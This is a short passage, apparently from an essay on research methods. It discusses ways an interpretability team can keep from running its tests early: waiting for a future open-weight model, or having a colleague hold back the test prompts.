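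Thomas and colleagues closed the second loophole by waiting for a model that did not exist yet, so nobody could have run the experiment early. An interpretability team could do the same with the next open-weight model in a family, though it would need to train a new dictionary for that model and might wait months for its release. Having a colleague keep the test prompts, as in the imaginary team's case, is an easier substitute, provided the colleague really does withhold them.
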